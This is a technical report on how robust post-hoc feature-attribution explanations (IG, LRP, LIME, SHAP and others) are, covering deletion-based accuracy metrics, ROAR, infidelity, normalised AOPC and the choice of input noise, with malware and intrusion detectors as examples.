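# Robustness of post-hoc explanations: how much their accuracy varies when inputs are noisy

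## What post-hoc explanations are, and what accuracy and stability mean for them

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output, made afterwards without changing the model or its predictions. The most common kind is feature attribution, which gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a permission that an app requests) a number for its contribution to the output. People use these explanations because they can't tell what a neural network has learned by reading its parameters. The alternative is to build a model simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of if-then rules. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, call this model-based interpretability and note that it can reduce predictive accuracy on complex data.

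For example, in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) rebuilt Drebin+, an Android malware detector, as a neural network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons each. Its inputs are thousands of features of an app, including the permissions it requests, the calls in its code and the network addresses it contains. They trained it on three quarters of a set of 129,013 apps, and it classified 98% of the rest correctly. When the detector flags an app, an analyst sees a label and a score. An explanation method adds a ranking of the features, and the analyst typically reads the top ten. For malicious apps, the high-ranking features included the permission to send text messages and a call that looks up the country of the SIM card. Both fit FakeInstaller, a known malware family that makes money by secretly texting premium numbers.

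Before relying on that list, the analyst needs to know whether the detector really used those ten features, since they could look plausible even if it did not. Warnecke and colleagues ran six explanation methods on the same predictions and found that the top-ranked features differed considerably between methods. On one of their four systems, a detector of vulnerabilities in source code, every method produced a different top ten. The analyst also needs to know how much the quality of the list depends on small details of this particular app. Malware of one family differs slightly from copy to copy, and an explanation method that is accurate on one copy and wrong on the next is unreliable for both.

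### How the main methods work

The plain gradient is the oldest method in common use. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) took the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel of an image. A large derivative means that a small change to the pixel changes the score a lot, and a single backward pass through the network computes the derivatives for all pixels. But a derivative only describes how the model behaves very close to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the method assigns no importance to the model's only feature.

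Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), starts from a neutral baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$, and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 along half of the path and 0 along the other half. The feature therefore receives 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in the output. Attributions always sum to the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline.

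Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also divides up the output score, but does so by passing it backwards through the network. Each neuron splits its share among the neurons that fed it, and the total stays the same at every layer. In the basic version, the split is proportional to what each of those neurons contributed. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), who describe the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, point out that many splitting rules conserve the total and that some of them give meaningless results, so the choice of rule matters.

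*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) applies to convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small filters. It takes the maps from the last convolutional layer, each of which records where in the image one filter responded. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive part as a heat map. For VGG, a widely used image classifier, the heat map has only 14 × 14 cells, so Grad-CAM can pick out regions but not individual pixels.

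LIME and SHAP need no access to the model's internals. LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), makes altered copies of an input by switching off random subsets of its features, then runs the model on each copy. It fits a linear model to the resulting scores, giving more weight to copies close to the original and limiting the number of features used. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation. LIME aims for local fidelity, meaning agreement with the original model near this one input. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the original model is strongly curved even near the input.

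SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. If features are added one at a time in some order, each one shifts the expected output by some amount. A feature's Shapley value is its average shift over all possible orders. Exact computation soon becomes infeasible because the number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, therefore estimate the values with Kernel SHAP, which samples subsets and fits a weighted linear regression, much as LIME does. The weights are chosen so that the regression recovers Shapley values.

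These methods can disagree even when none of them contains an error. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). IG gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value along the whole path and so determines the output. Shapley values give each variable half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

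Some post-hoc explanations identify parts of the model rather than parts of the input. One example is a circuit, a small part of a neural network that researchers consider responsible for a given behaviour. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) counts a circuit as faithful if the behaviour survives when researchers disable everything outside it. Researchers searching for circuits usually assume that each behaviour has one stable circuit, but recent work increasingly challenges this assumption, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026).

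A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on a frozen model's saved activations. It rewrites those activations as a few active features from a large set. The set is large because researchers hypothesize that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains.

### Two meanings of descriptive accuracy

Murdoch and colleagues judge an interpretation by predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevancy. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data. Descriptive accuracy is the degree to which the interpretation method "objectively captures the relationships learned by machine learning models". Relevancy is whether the result gives a particular audience insight into its problem. For example, a doctor with one patient and an engineer checking for racial bias want different things from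 the same model. Post-hoc explanations interpret a model that is already trained, so its predictive accuracy is fixed and only descriptive accuracy and relevancy are left to judge.

One of their cases shows why a model's errors should be kept separate from errors in its explanation. Researchers fitted a readable model of death risk to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients and found that it linked asthma to a lower risk of dying. This was a correct description of the model, but relying on it for medical decisions would have been dangerous, because patients with asthma had survived more often thanks to the aggressive care that hospitals gave them. Similarly, the detector Drebin+ treated a combination of touchscreen support, a launcher entry and internet permission as a sign of a harmless app, though all three are also common in malware. An accurate explanation of Drebin+ has to list those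 features, even if they look odd to an analyst.

For the same reason, an explanation's agreement with experts is different from its accuracy. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) scores an explanation partly by how many of the features security analysts consider important appear among its top-ranked features. If the detector relies on a feature the analysts did not think of, an accurate explanation will score badly on this measure.

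In security research, "descriptive accuracy" has a narrower meaning. No one can directly observe what a deep network relied on, so Warnecke and colleagues remove the *k* features that the explanation ranks highest and run the model again. Their descriptive accuracy is the score that remains for the original prediction, so a lower number is better. The score drop, the amount by which the score falls, carries the same information, but a larger drop means a more accurate explanation. It is one way to measure the broad notion of Murdoch and colleagues, and a method can do well on it but still serve the analyst poorly in other respects, for instance by marking thousands of features as relevant.

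### Four meanings of robustness

The terms for how much explanations vary are even less consistent. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that one paper may call a property robustness where another calls it stability or even fidelity. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mishra, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) reports the same lack of agreement, and sorts the literature by whether the input, the model or the settings of the explanation method change. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) uses "continuity" instead of robustness or stability, partly to avoid confusion with the robustness of the model itself. In *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025), an explanation is robust only if different methods agree on it, while in *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025), stability is the similarity of explanations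 across alerts from one class of attack. A claim that a method is "stable" therefore means little until one knows what varied and what was compared, and four of the meanings need separate names.

*Run-to-run stability* is how closely a method's explanations agree when it is applied again to the same input. Warnecke and colleagues, who call it stability, measured it as the share of top-ranked features that two runs have in common. On Drebin+, with lists of ten, the share was 0.48 for LIME and 0.26 for SHAP, so an analyst who ran SHAP a second time would on average see fewer than three of the ten features again. Gradients, IG and LRP all scored 1 because they involve no random sampling. A score of 1 is not evidence of accuracy, since a program that always returned the same ten arbitrary features would also get it. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar,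 Syu and colleagues, 2026) also uses "stability" in this sense, and lists it with fidelity, sparsity and speed among the things that security analysts need.

*Input stability* is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, call it robustness to local perturbations and consider it crucial for a meaningful explanation. Input stability depends on the model as well as the explanation method. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, applied one version of SHAP to several detectors of attacks on internet-connected devices, using only noise that did not change the predicted class and barely changed the confidence. Explanations of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, were the most stable overall. Explanations of XGBoost, another combination of trees, had more of their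 top features replaced under the same noise. Circuits can be unstable in a related way. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites work in which the circuit changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts that defined the behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether input stability is evidence that an explanation is right.

*Adversarial robustness* is resistance to input changes that someone deliberately chooses to alter the explanation. Warnecke and colleagues describe an attack on gradient-type methods that searches for a small input change that keeps the classification the same but produces whatever explanation the attacker wants. Random noise is a much milder test because it samples typical changes rather than searching for the worst one. A method can therefore be stable under noise and still be vulnerable to an attack.

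This report examines the *variance of accuracy*, which is how much the score drop, or another accuracy measure, varies across noisy copies of an input. To measure it, one adds noise to the input many times, explains the model's output on each copy, and calculates the spread in the explanations' accuracy. Unlike input stability, which compares the explanations with each other, this compares each explanation with the model's behaviour. If two permissions count equally in the detector's score and noise makes one replace the other in tenth place, the list changes but the score drop stays the same. Conversely, input stability is perfect but accuracy varies if the ten features stay the same while the detector depends heavily on an eleventh for some of the noisy copies.

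The established term closest to variance of accuracy is probably what Subhash and colleagues call homogeneity, the degree to which a property such as fidelity has the same value across different inputs. They are mostly concerned with subgroups, for example whether explanations are less accurate for one demographic group than for another. Variance of accuracy is instead measured across noisy copies of a single input.

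### Trueness and precision

The science of measurement has a pair of terms for what is at stake, usually illustrated with shots at a target. Trueness is closeness to the right answer on average: the shots may be scattered, but they centre on the bullseye. Precision is small spread: the shots land close together, possibly in a corner of the target. (Machine learning also uses "precision" for the share of alarms that are correct, which is unrelated.)

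For an explanation method, each shot is the accuracy of the explanation for one noisy copy. Here are invented score drops for three methods, each applied to the same five copies of a malicious app:

| Method | Score drop on each copy | Average | Largest minus smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58, 0.59, 0.60, 0.61, 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

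The average score drop measures trueness, and it is the same for A and B. The spread of the drops, usually reported as variance, measures precision, and B's is much larger than A's. An analyst who gets a single list from B cannot tell whether its features decided the alarm or hardly mattered. C is the most precise of the three but the least useful, because it reliably picks features that the detector barely relies on. Murdoch and colleagues similarly note that good average predictive accuracy can hide a much higher error rate for one class.

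Unlike a shot at a target, which can miss on any side, a score drop can only fall short of the largest drop that removing any *k* features would cause. If that maximum is about the same for every copy, a method whose average is close to it has little room to vary, so variance is most informative for methods of middling accuracy. The maximum is usually unknown, because finding it would mean trying every possible set of *k* features. We can therefore use average score drops to tell which of two methods is closer to the maximum, but seldom how far either is from it.

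## Measuring descriptive accuracy by removing features

If the ten features at the top of an analyst's list really drove the alarm, the detector's score should fall sharply once they are gone. Testing this takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the input, and note the predicted class and its score.
2. Run the explanation method and rank the features from highest to lowest.
3. Remove the top *k* features, run the model again, and record the score for the original class, even if the model now predicts another one.
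4. Repeat for several values of *k*, plot the scores against *k*, and calculate the area under the curve.

A network with a fixed number of inputs can't run with some of them missing. "Removing" a feature therefore means overwriting its value with one that should carry no information, most often zero. Warnecke and colleagues define descriptive accuracy as the score that is left:

$$\mathrm{DA}_k(x, f_N) = f_N(x \mid x_1 = 0, \ldots, x_k = 0)_c$$

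Here $f_N$ is the network, $x_1, \ldots, x_k$ are the *k* highest-ranked features of the input $x$, and $c$ is the original class. A lower $\mathrm{DA}_k$ means a larger score drop, $f_N(x)_c - \mathrm{DA}_k$. On any single input, both measures rank explanation methods in the same order because the original score is the same for every method.

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, use a toy model that is small enough to check by hand. Its score is $0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. An input with all four features scores 1, and the weights are the features' true contributions. Suppose explanation A ranks the features correctly, as $x_4, x_2, x_1, x_3$, while explanation B ranks them $x_3, x_2, x_4, x_1$:

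| Features removed | A: score left | A: score drop | B: score left | B: score drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

After one removal, A's drop is four times as large as B's. After four removals the drops are equal, because nothing is left to remove. A single value of *k* can therefore hide a difference, and most evaluations average over several. The average drop is 0.75 for A and 0.575 for B. Its usual name is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

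$$\mathrm{AOPC}(f, x, r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ f(x) - f(p(x, r_{1:i})) \right]$$

where $N$ is the number of features, $r$ is the ranking, and $p$ removes the first $i$ features in it.

Other researchers use the same idea with different settings. In work on images, the curve of remaining scores is called a deletion curve. An insertion curve starts from an empty image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a fast rise is good. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) deletes pixels in 100 steps and replaces them with the dataset's average colour. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of the words or word pieces at a time. It records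 how often the prediction flips, so a larger area under its deletion curve is better.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that these measures are not equivalent. Even the order in which they rank features can differ. The survey describes removing the features with the largest attributions regardless of sign, whereas Warnecke and colleagues remove those that count most in favour of the prediction. Ignoring sign puts features that count strongly against the prediction near the top of the ranking, and removing them raises the score.

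### The comparison on four security systems

Warnecke and colleagues applied the test in 2019, when security researchers had barely examined explanation methods developed for images. They compared the plain gradient, IG, LRP, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA. LEMNA is a method designed for security that resembles LIME but fits a weighted mixture of linear models instead of a single one. They rebuilt four detectors from earlier papers and chose a replacement value to suit each type of input:

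| System | What it examines | Data | Accuracy | Replacement for a removed feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Android apps, through thousands of listed features | 129,013 apps | 98.0% | Zero |
| Mimicus+ | PDF files, through 135 features of the document | 10,000 files | 99.4% | Zero |
| DAMD | Android apps, through their raw instructions | 2,123 apps | 94.9% | An instruction that does nothing |
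| VulDeePecker | C and C++ code, in snippets of 50 tokens | 39,757 snippets | 90.8% | A vector of zeros |

One VulDeePecker snippet shows why descriptive accuracy needs to be tested. The snippet contained a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. IG highlighted a call that fills a block of memory. LIME highlighted a later call that copies the block, and treated the filling call as evidence against a vulnerability. Both explanations look reasonable to a programmer, so choosing between them requires removing the top tokens of each and seeing which removal affects the detector more.

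The results for all samples, as areas under the average curve of remaining scores, were as follows (lower is better):

| System | IG | LRP | Gradient | LIME | LEMNA | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.446 | 0.474 | 0.472 | 0.580 | 0.656 | 0.891 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.206 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.257 | 0.405 | 0.565 |
| DAMD | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.858 | 0.919 | 0.983 | 0.966 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.574 | 0.625 | 0.856 | 0.571 | 0.764 | 0.869 |

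IG was the most accurate method on three systems and practically tied with LIME on the fourth. LRP was close behind except on VulDeePecker. The plain gradient did as well as LRP on the two simpler networks, Drebin+ and Mimicus+, but was among the weaker methods on the other two. On DAMD, whose inputs can have more than half a million instructions, only IG and LRP found features whose removal changed the result much. SHAP came last on three systems and second to last on DAMD.

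Warnecke and colleagues attribute the advantage of IG and LRP to their access to the network's internals, which LIME, SHAP and LEMNA have to approximate from outside. SHAP also sometimes failed outright, returning only zeros for one harmless app because none of its random changes to the app switched the detector's label. Its poor result is thus partly due to the difficulty of sampling very large inputs, and may not carry over to models with a few dozen features. Since each figure summarises an average curve, the table measures trueness but not precision.

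### What to put in place of a removed feature

Removing features can lower a score because the model has lost information it relied on, or because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data and the model responds to it erratically. Only a drop caused by lost information is evidence that the explanation was right. The value used to replace the removed features determines how much each cause contributes to the drop.

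Setting features to zero works fairly well for Drebin+, where zero means that the app lacks the feature. Some combinations will still be odd, such as an app whose code sends text messages but which never requests permission to do so. In an image, however, zero is black. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes black cats from white cats. Setting parts of a black cat to zero paints them black, which removes nothing and may even raise the score for "black cat". Using the dataset's average colour avoids this problem, but a photograph with half its pixels in one flat colour is still unlike any real photograph.

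A milder test adds a little random noise to the top *k* features and averages the change in the score over many draws. This differs from adding noise to the whole input to see whether accuracy varies. The input stays realistic but also keeps most of its information, so the test measures how sensitive the model is to small changes in those features, which can give a different result from removing them.

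The way features are removed partly determines which explanation method scores best. Suppose a linear model has one feature with weight 0.1 and value 5, and another with weight 0.3 and value 1. Setting them to zero lowers the output by 0.5 and 0.3 respectively, so the first feature matters more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the output by 0.05 and 0.15 on average, so the second matters more. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025) proves that, for linear models, integrated gradients (IG) gets the best possible deletion score when features are set to zero, and the plain gradient does when uniform noise is added.

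The same problem appears in real networks. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 photographs with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and the deletion ranking changed greatly depending on the replacement. Insertion rankings were more stable because 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the image was still far from the training data, so this stability is not an advantage. Existing replacements also involved a trade-off, because those that erased more information pushed the image further from the training data. With most of them, the classifier assigned a class with high confidence even when the replacement covered the entire image.

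Their solution is to compute a replacement image for each model, optimised so that the activity in the network's last hidden layer is zero. This improves the trade-off but does not remove it. A simpler precaution is to repeat the evaluation with more than one replacement, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* does, and to trust a difference between methods only if it appears with every replacement.

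Partial masking removes only part of each feature. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, apply it to language models, which represent each token (a word or word piece) as a vector of numbers. They set randomly chosen entries of each vector to zero, with more zeros for tokens that have higher importance scores in the explanation. This uses the whole explanation instead of only its top *k* features. Partial masking can therefore give different scores to two explanations that pick the same two words but weight them differently, whereas removing those words completely gives both explanations the same score.

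To check whether partial masking improved on complete removal, Zhao and Aletras counted how often a real explanation scored better than a random one under each measure. It did so in 52.9% of cases with partial masking and 39.4% with complete removal. Neither figure is much above the 50% expected by chance, although ties, which count as failures, may have lowered both. Partial masking also makes variance harder to study. The mask is random, so the measured accuracy of one explanation changes from draw to draw, and evaluators have to average over many masks before attributing any spread to the explanation method.

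The most elaborate option is to fill the gap with realistic content. FUD, a procedure by Zhu and colleagues, does this with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a plausible picture in many small steps. It keeps the pixels that the explanation ranks highest and replaces the rest with noise. The diffusion model then turns the noise into a natural-looking image, while FUD resets the kept pixels to their original values after every step. In the later steps, FUD also uses the classifier's gradient to push the new content away from the predicted class, so that it adds no evidence for that class. Because FUD removes the *least* important features, a higher remaining score is better, the opposite of $\mathrm{DA}_k$.

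The resulting images are much closer to real ones. Zhu and colleagues tested them with a detector of unnatural inputs, scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With ResNet-50, the detector scored 0.90 on images from ordinary insertion and deletion, and 0.69 on images from FUD. With FUD, the curves also fell more steadily as more features were removed. Filling the gaps takes about four seconds per image, while setting pixels to zero takes practically no time.

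FUD changes which methods look accurate. Boundary-based Integrated Gradients, a variant of IG, came ninth of eleven methods on deletion and first on FUD. This doesn't prove that its deletion ranking was wrong, because deletion tests whether the score falls without the top features, while FUD tests whether it holds up with only those features. A method could do well on one test and badly on the other even if the removed features were replaced perfectly.

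Picard and colleagues also object to generated fills in general. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a generator that has to replace the dog or the background will probably paint more snow, which is the evidence the test was supposed to remove. FUD's push away from the predicted class addresses this problem, but a low score may then partly reflect the push. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the push would have this adversarial effect if they kept only the unimportant features, which is one reason they do not run the test in that direction.

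### Retraining the model after removal

Another way to deal with unnatural inputs is to train the model on them. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the intact photographs to 0.5% on the degraded ones. New networks trained on photographs degraded in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to the network rather than from missing information.

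In Hooker and colleagues' procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), an explanation method ranks the pixels of every training and test image. ROAR replaces a fixed share of the pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. A large loss of accuracy counts in favour of the explanation method. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods at several levels of removal, training five networks each time to average out chance differences. The plain gradient and IG did no better than a random choice of pixels, and often did worse. Only two families of methods clearly beat random choice, and both combine many explanations of noisy copies of the image.

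ROAR measures the accuracy of retrained networks, whereas the explanations describe the original one, so its results don't show that IG describes a network worse than random pixels do. Suppose two permissions always occur together in the training apps, and a malware detector uses only one of them. An explanation that names this permission is correct. But if ROAR removes it, the new detector learns to use the other permission, its accuracy stays the same, and the explanation looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model has changed and that duplicated information can keep accuracy from falling. They suggest removing features at several levels, so that accuracy eventually falls once the last duplicate is removed. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR is more informative about which features matter in the dataset than about one particular model.

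The same issue arises with the artificial data that Hooker and colleagues use to justify retraining. They generated points with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy held until they began removing the informative features, which they interpreted as a success for ROAR. However, all 16 features also shared a common noise term, and a linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to subtract that noise from the other four. The original model probably did rely on them, so the quick fall was at least partly correct as a measure of what that model used.

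Retraining has two further weaknesses. First, the outline of the removed area can give away the class. For example, a new network can learn to identify a cat from a cat-shaped hole. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reports that a later method, ROAD, exposed this leak and fills the holes instead of retraining. Second, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD are biased towards blurry explanations.

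ROAR is therefore better suited to finding which features a task requires, while removing features without retraining is better suited to finding which features a particular trained model relied on. The rest of this discussion uses score drops measured on the original model, without retraining.

The distinction matters in intrusion detection research, where "descriptive accuracy" can refer to either measure. Arreche and Abdallah (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*, take their six criteria from Warnecke and colleagues, but they measure descriptive accuracy by leaving out the top features in both training and testing and recording how much accuracy the detector loses, which is close to ROAR. Their figure describes a detector's performance on a whole dataset, whereas $\mathrm{DA}_k$ describes the score for a single prediction,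 so the two are not comparable even when the explanation method and the data are the same.

### Infidelity

Removal curves depend only on the order of the features. If explanation A in the toy example doubled all its numbers, its curve would not change, although it would now claim that the features contribute twice as much as they do. The main alternative, infidelity, also checks the numbers. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

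$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^{T}\Phi(f, x) - \left(f(x) - f(x - I)\right)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\Phi(f, x)$ is the explanation, a list with one numerical attribution per feature, and $I$ is a random change that the evaluator subtracts from the input. The term $I^{T}\Phi$ multiplies each feature's change by its attribution and sums the results to give the score drop that the explanation predicts. The actual drop is $f(x) - f(x - I)$. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two drops, so lower is better and zero is perfect.

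In the toy model, removing $x_4$ lowers the score by 0.4. The correct explanation predicts this drop exactly, so its squared error is zero, while the doubled explanation predicts a drop of 0.8 and has a squared error of 0.16.

The evaluator still has to choose the changes $I$, and this choice affects the result just as the choice of replacement affects a removal curve. Yeh and colleagues proved that different choices make different methods optimal. If $I$ is a tiny change to one feature at a time, the best explanation is the gradient. If $I$ removes random groups of features with a certain weighting, the best explanation multiplied by the input is the Shapley value. A low infidelity therefore means that the explanation predicts the model's response to the chosen kind of change, but not necessarily to others.

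There is some evidence that the measure is useful to people. Yeh and colleagues trained one model to classify pictures of birds and frogs by the image and another to classify them by the caption beside it, then asked 16 people to tell from explanations which half the model had used. People were right 47% of the time with plain gradients (infidelity 0.55), which is about the rate of guessing, 53% with IG (0.35), and 88% with an explanation optimised to have zero infidelity. The study was small, and the setting was about as favourable as possible because the changes $I$ removed exactly the two halves that people had to choose between.

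Infidelity has no fixed scale, because the size of the error depends on how much the model's output itself changes. The plain gradient had an infidelity of 15.99 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images, and 0.25 on ImageNet, but this doesn't mean that it explains ImageNet models 64 times better.

### Comparing scores across models

Removal curves have the same weakness, even though their scores usually lie between 0 and 1. Edin and colleagues show this with a second toy model, $0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$, which also outputs 1 when all the features are present but depends heavily on $x_3$. A correct explanation ranks $x_3$ first, and removing the features in its order gives cumulative drops of 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, which average 0.90. The average for the first model is only 0.75, although its explanation is equally accurate. The second model's average is higher only because it relies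 on fewer features.

The score also depends on how the model combines features. Suppose a model adds 0.7 if either $x_1$ or $x_2$ is present, and 0.3 if either $x_3$ or $x_4$ is. Removing $x_1$ alone doesn't change the output, because $x_2$ still adds the 0.7. Even with the best order of removal, the total drop in output, averaged over the four steps, is 0.6. If the model requires both features of each pair, removing either one cancels the pair's whole contribution, and the best order averages 0.925.

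Normalised AOPC corrects for this by placing the score between the lowest and the highest values that any ranking could achieve for the same model and input:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{highest}} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

For the first toy model, the limits are 0.5 and 0.75, so explanation A gets 1 and explanation B, with 0.575, gets 0.3. The correct explanation of the second model also gets 1. Zhao and Aletras use a correction that takes less computation, which divides the drop by the drop from removing every feature. This adjusts for differences in models' starting scores, but it would not help here. Removing every feature takes both toy models from 1 to 0, so the correction would divide by 1 and leave their figures at 0.75 and 0.90.

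The differences are just as large in real models. Edin and colleagues computed the limits for several language models on the same short restaurant and business reviews. The highest achievable AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. They found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared raw scores across models, some to argue that a new way of training makes models easier to explain. By the same reasoning, IG's lower score on Mimicus+ (0.206) than on VulDeePecker (0.574) does not show that it explains Mimicus+, the PDF detector, better. Scores in the table of Warnecke and colleagues' results can be compared only within a row, between methods applied to the same system.

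The limits are hard to find because trying every order of $N$ features takes $N!$ evaluations, which is about 479 million for 12 features. Edin and colleagues therefore use beam search, which builds the order one feature at a time and keeps only the most promising partial orders at each step. Keeping five was enough on most of their datasets, but one needed 1,000. With five, a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes.

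Normalisation is usually unnecessary for ranking explanation methods on a single model. It left such rankings almost unchanged, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.99 across five datasets, whereas for rankings of models the correlation fell as low as 0.25. But the limits also differ between inputs to the same model, so adding noise to an input can change them. If a noisy copy of an app makes the detector spread its reliance over more features, the score drop for a fixed *k* will shrink even when the explanation is as good as possible.

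## Choosing the noise and setting aside changed predictions

How much an explanation method's accuracy appears to vary depends on the kind of noise added to copies of the input, the amount of noise, and the treatment of copies for which the model's prediction changes.

### Kind, size and realism

The noise should resemble changes that the model will meet in use. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues chose speckle noise, JPEG compression and reduced contrast because these arise when hospitals record and store images. For a photograph, a slight rotation of the camera is just as realistic. Text can be paraphrased, and variables in source code could be renamed.

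Gaussian noise, which draws each change from a bell curve centred on zero, is a common default, but it does not suit yes-or-no features, such as whether an Android app requests a permission. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) adds Gaussian noise only to the numerical features of a table and switches each categorical feature to another value with a small probability, by default 5%. Its tables had at most 21 categorical features, so this changed about one per noisy copy. In a malware detector with 5,000 yes-or-no features, the same rate would change about 250 of them, and the copy would hardly be the same app. Switching a small, fixed number of features would be closer to how samples of one malware family differ from each other.

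Different kinds of noise can give different results. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) describes an experiment in which Pawlicki shuffled feature values, inserted medians or added Gaussian noise, and found that shuffling affected SHAP most. But shuffling can replace a record's value with one from a completely different record, so it may have affected SHAP most because it changed the data most. A fair comparison between kinds of noise has to use changes of the same size.

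No single noise level is right for every model. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added uniform noise of up to 0.05 to an image's pixels, and the classifier got about half of the noisy copies wrong. With noise of up to 0.06, it got 85% wrong. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.04, only about 25 of 1,000 copies kept the correct class. Vascotto and colleagues therefore tuned the noise level for each dataset until at least 95% of copies, on average, kept the original prediction. Their default was 0.05 standard deviations of each numerical feature, but they had to reduce it to 0.001 for an ocean dataset.

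Noise can also produce inputs that could not exist, because it changes related features separately. To avoid this, Vascotto and colleagues group real records into small clusters and move the input about 5% of the way towards the central record of a nearby cluster. Explanations were more stable on inputs altered this way than on randomly altered ones. They treat this as something any good measure of stability should show. However, they tuned both procedures by the share of predictions that stayed the same, not by how far the inputs moved, so some of the difference in stability may come from the size of the noise rather than its realism.

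### A recipe for network traffic

Tolay's test of intrusion detectors is specific enough to copy:

1. Take 100 records of network traffic, half of them attacks.
2. Make ten candidate copies of each by adding noise to nine continuous features, such as the traffic rate and the average packet size. The scale of the noise is 0.01 of the feature's interquartile range, the width of the middle half of its values. Leave flags, protocol indicators and counts alone.
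3. Clip each altered value to the range between the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles of real data, and allow no negative values.
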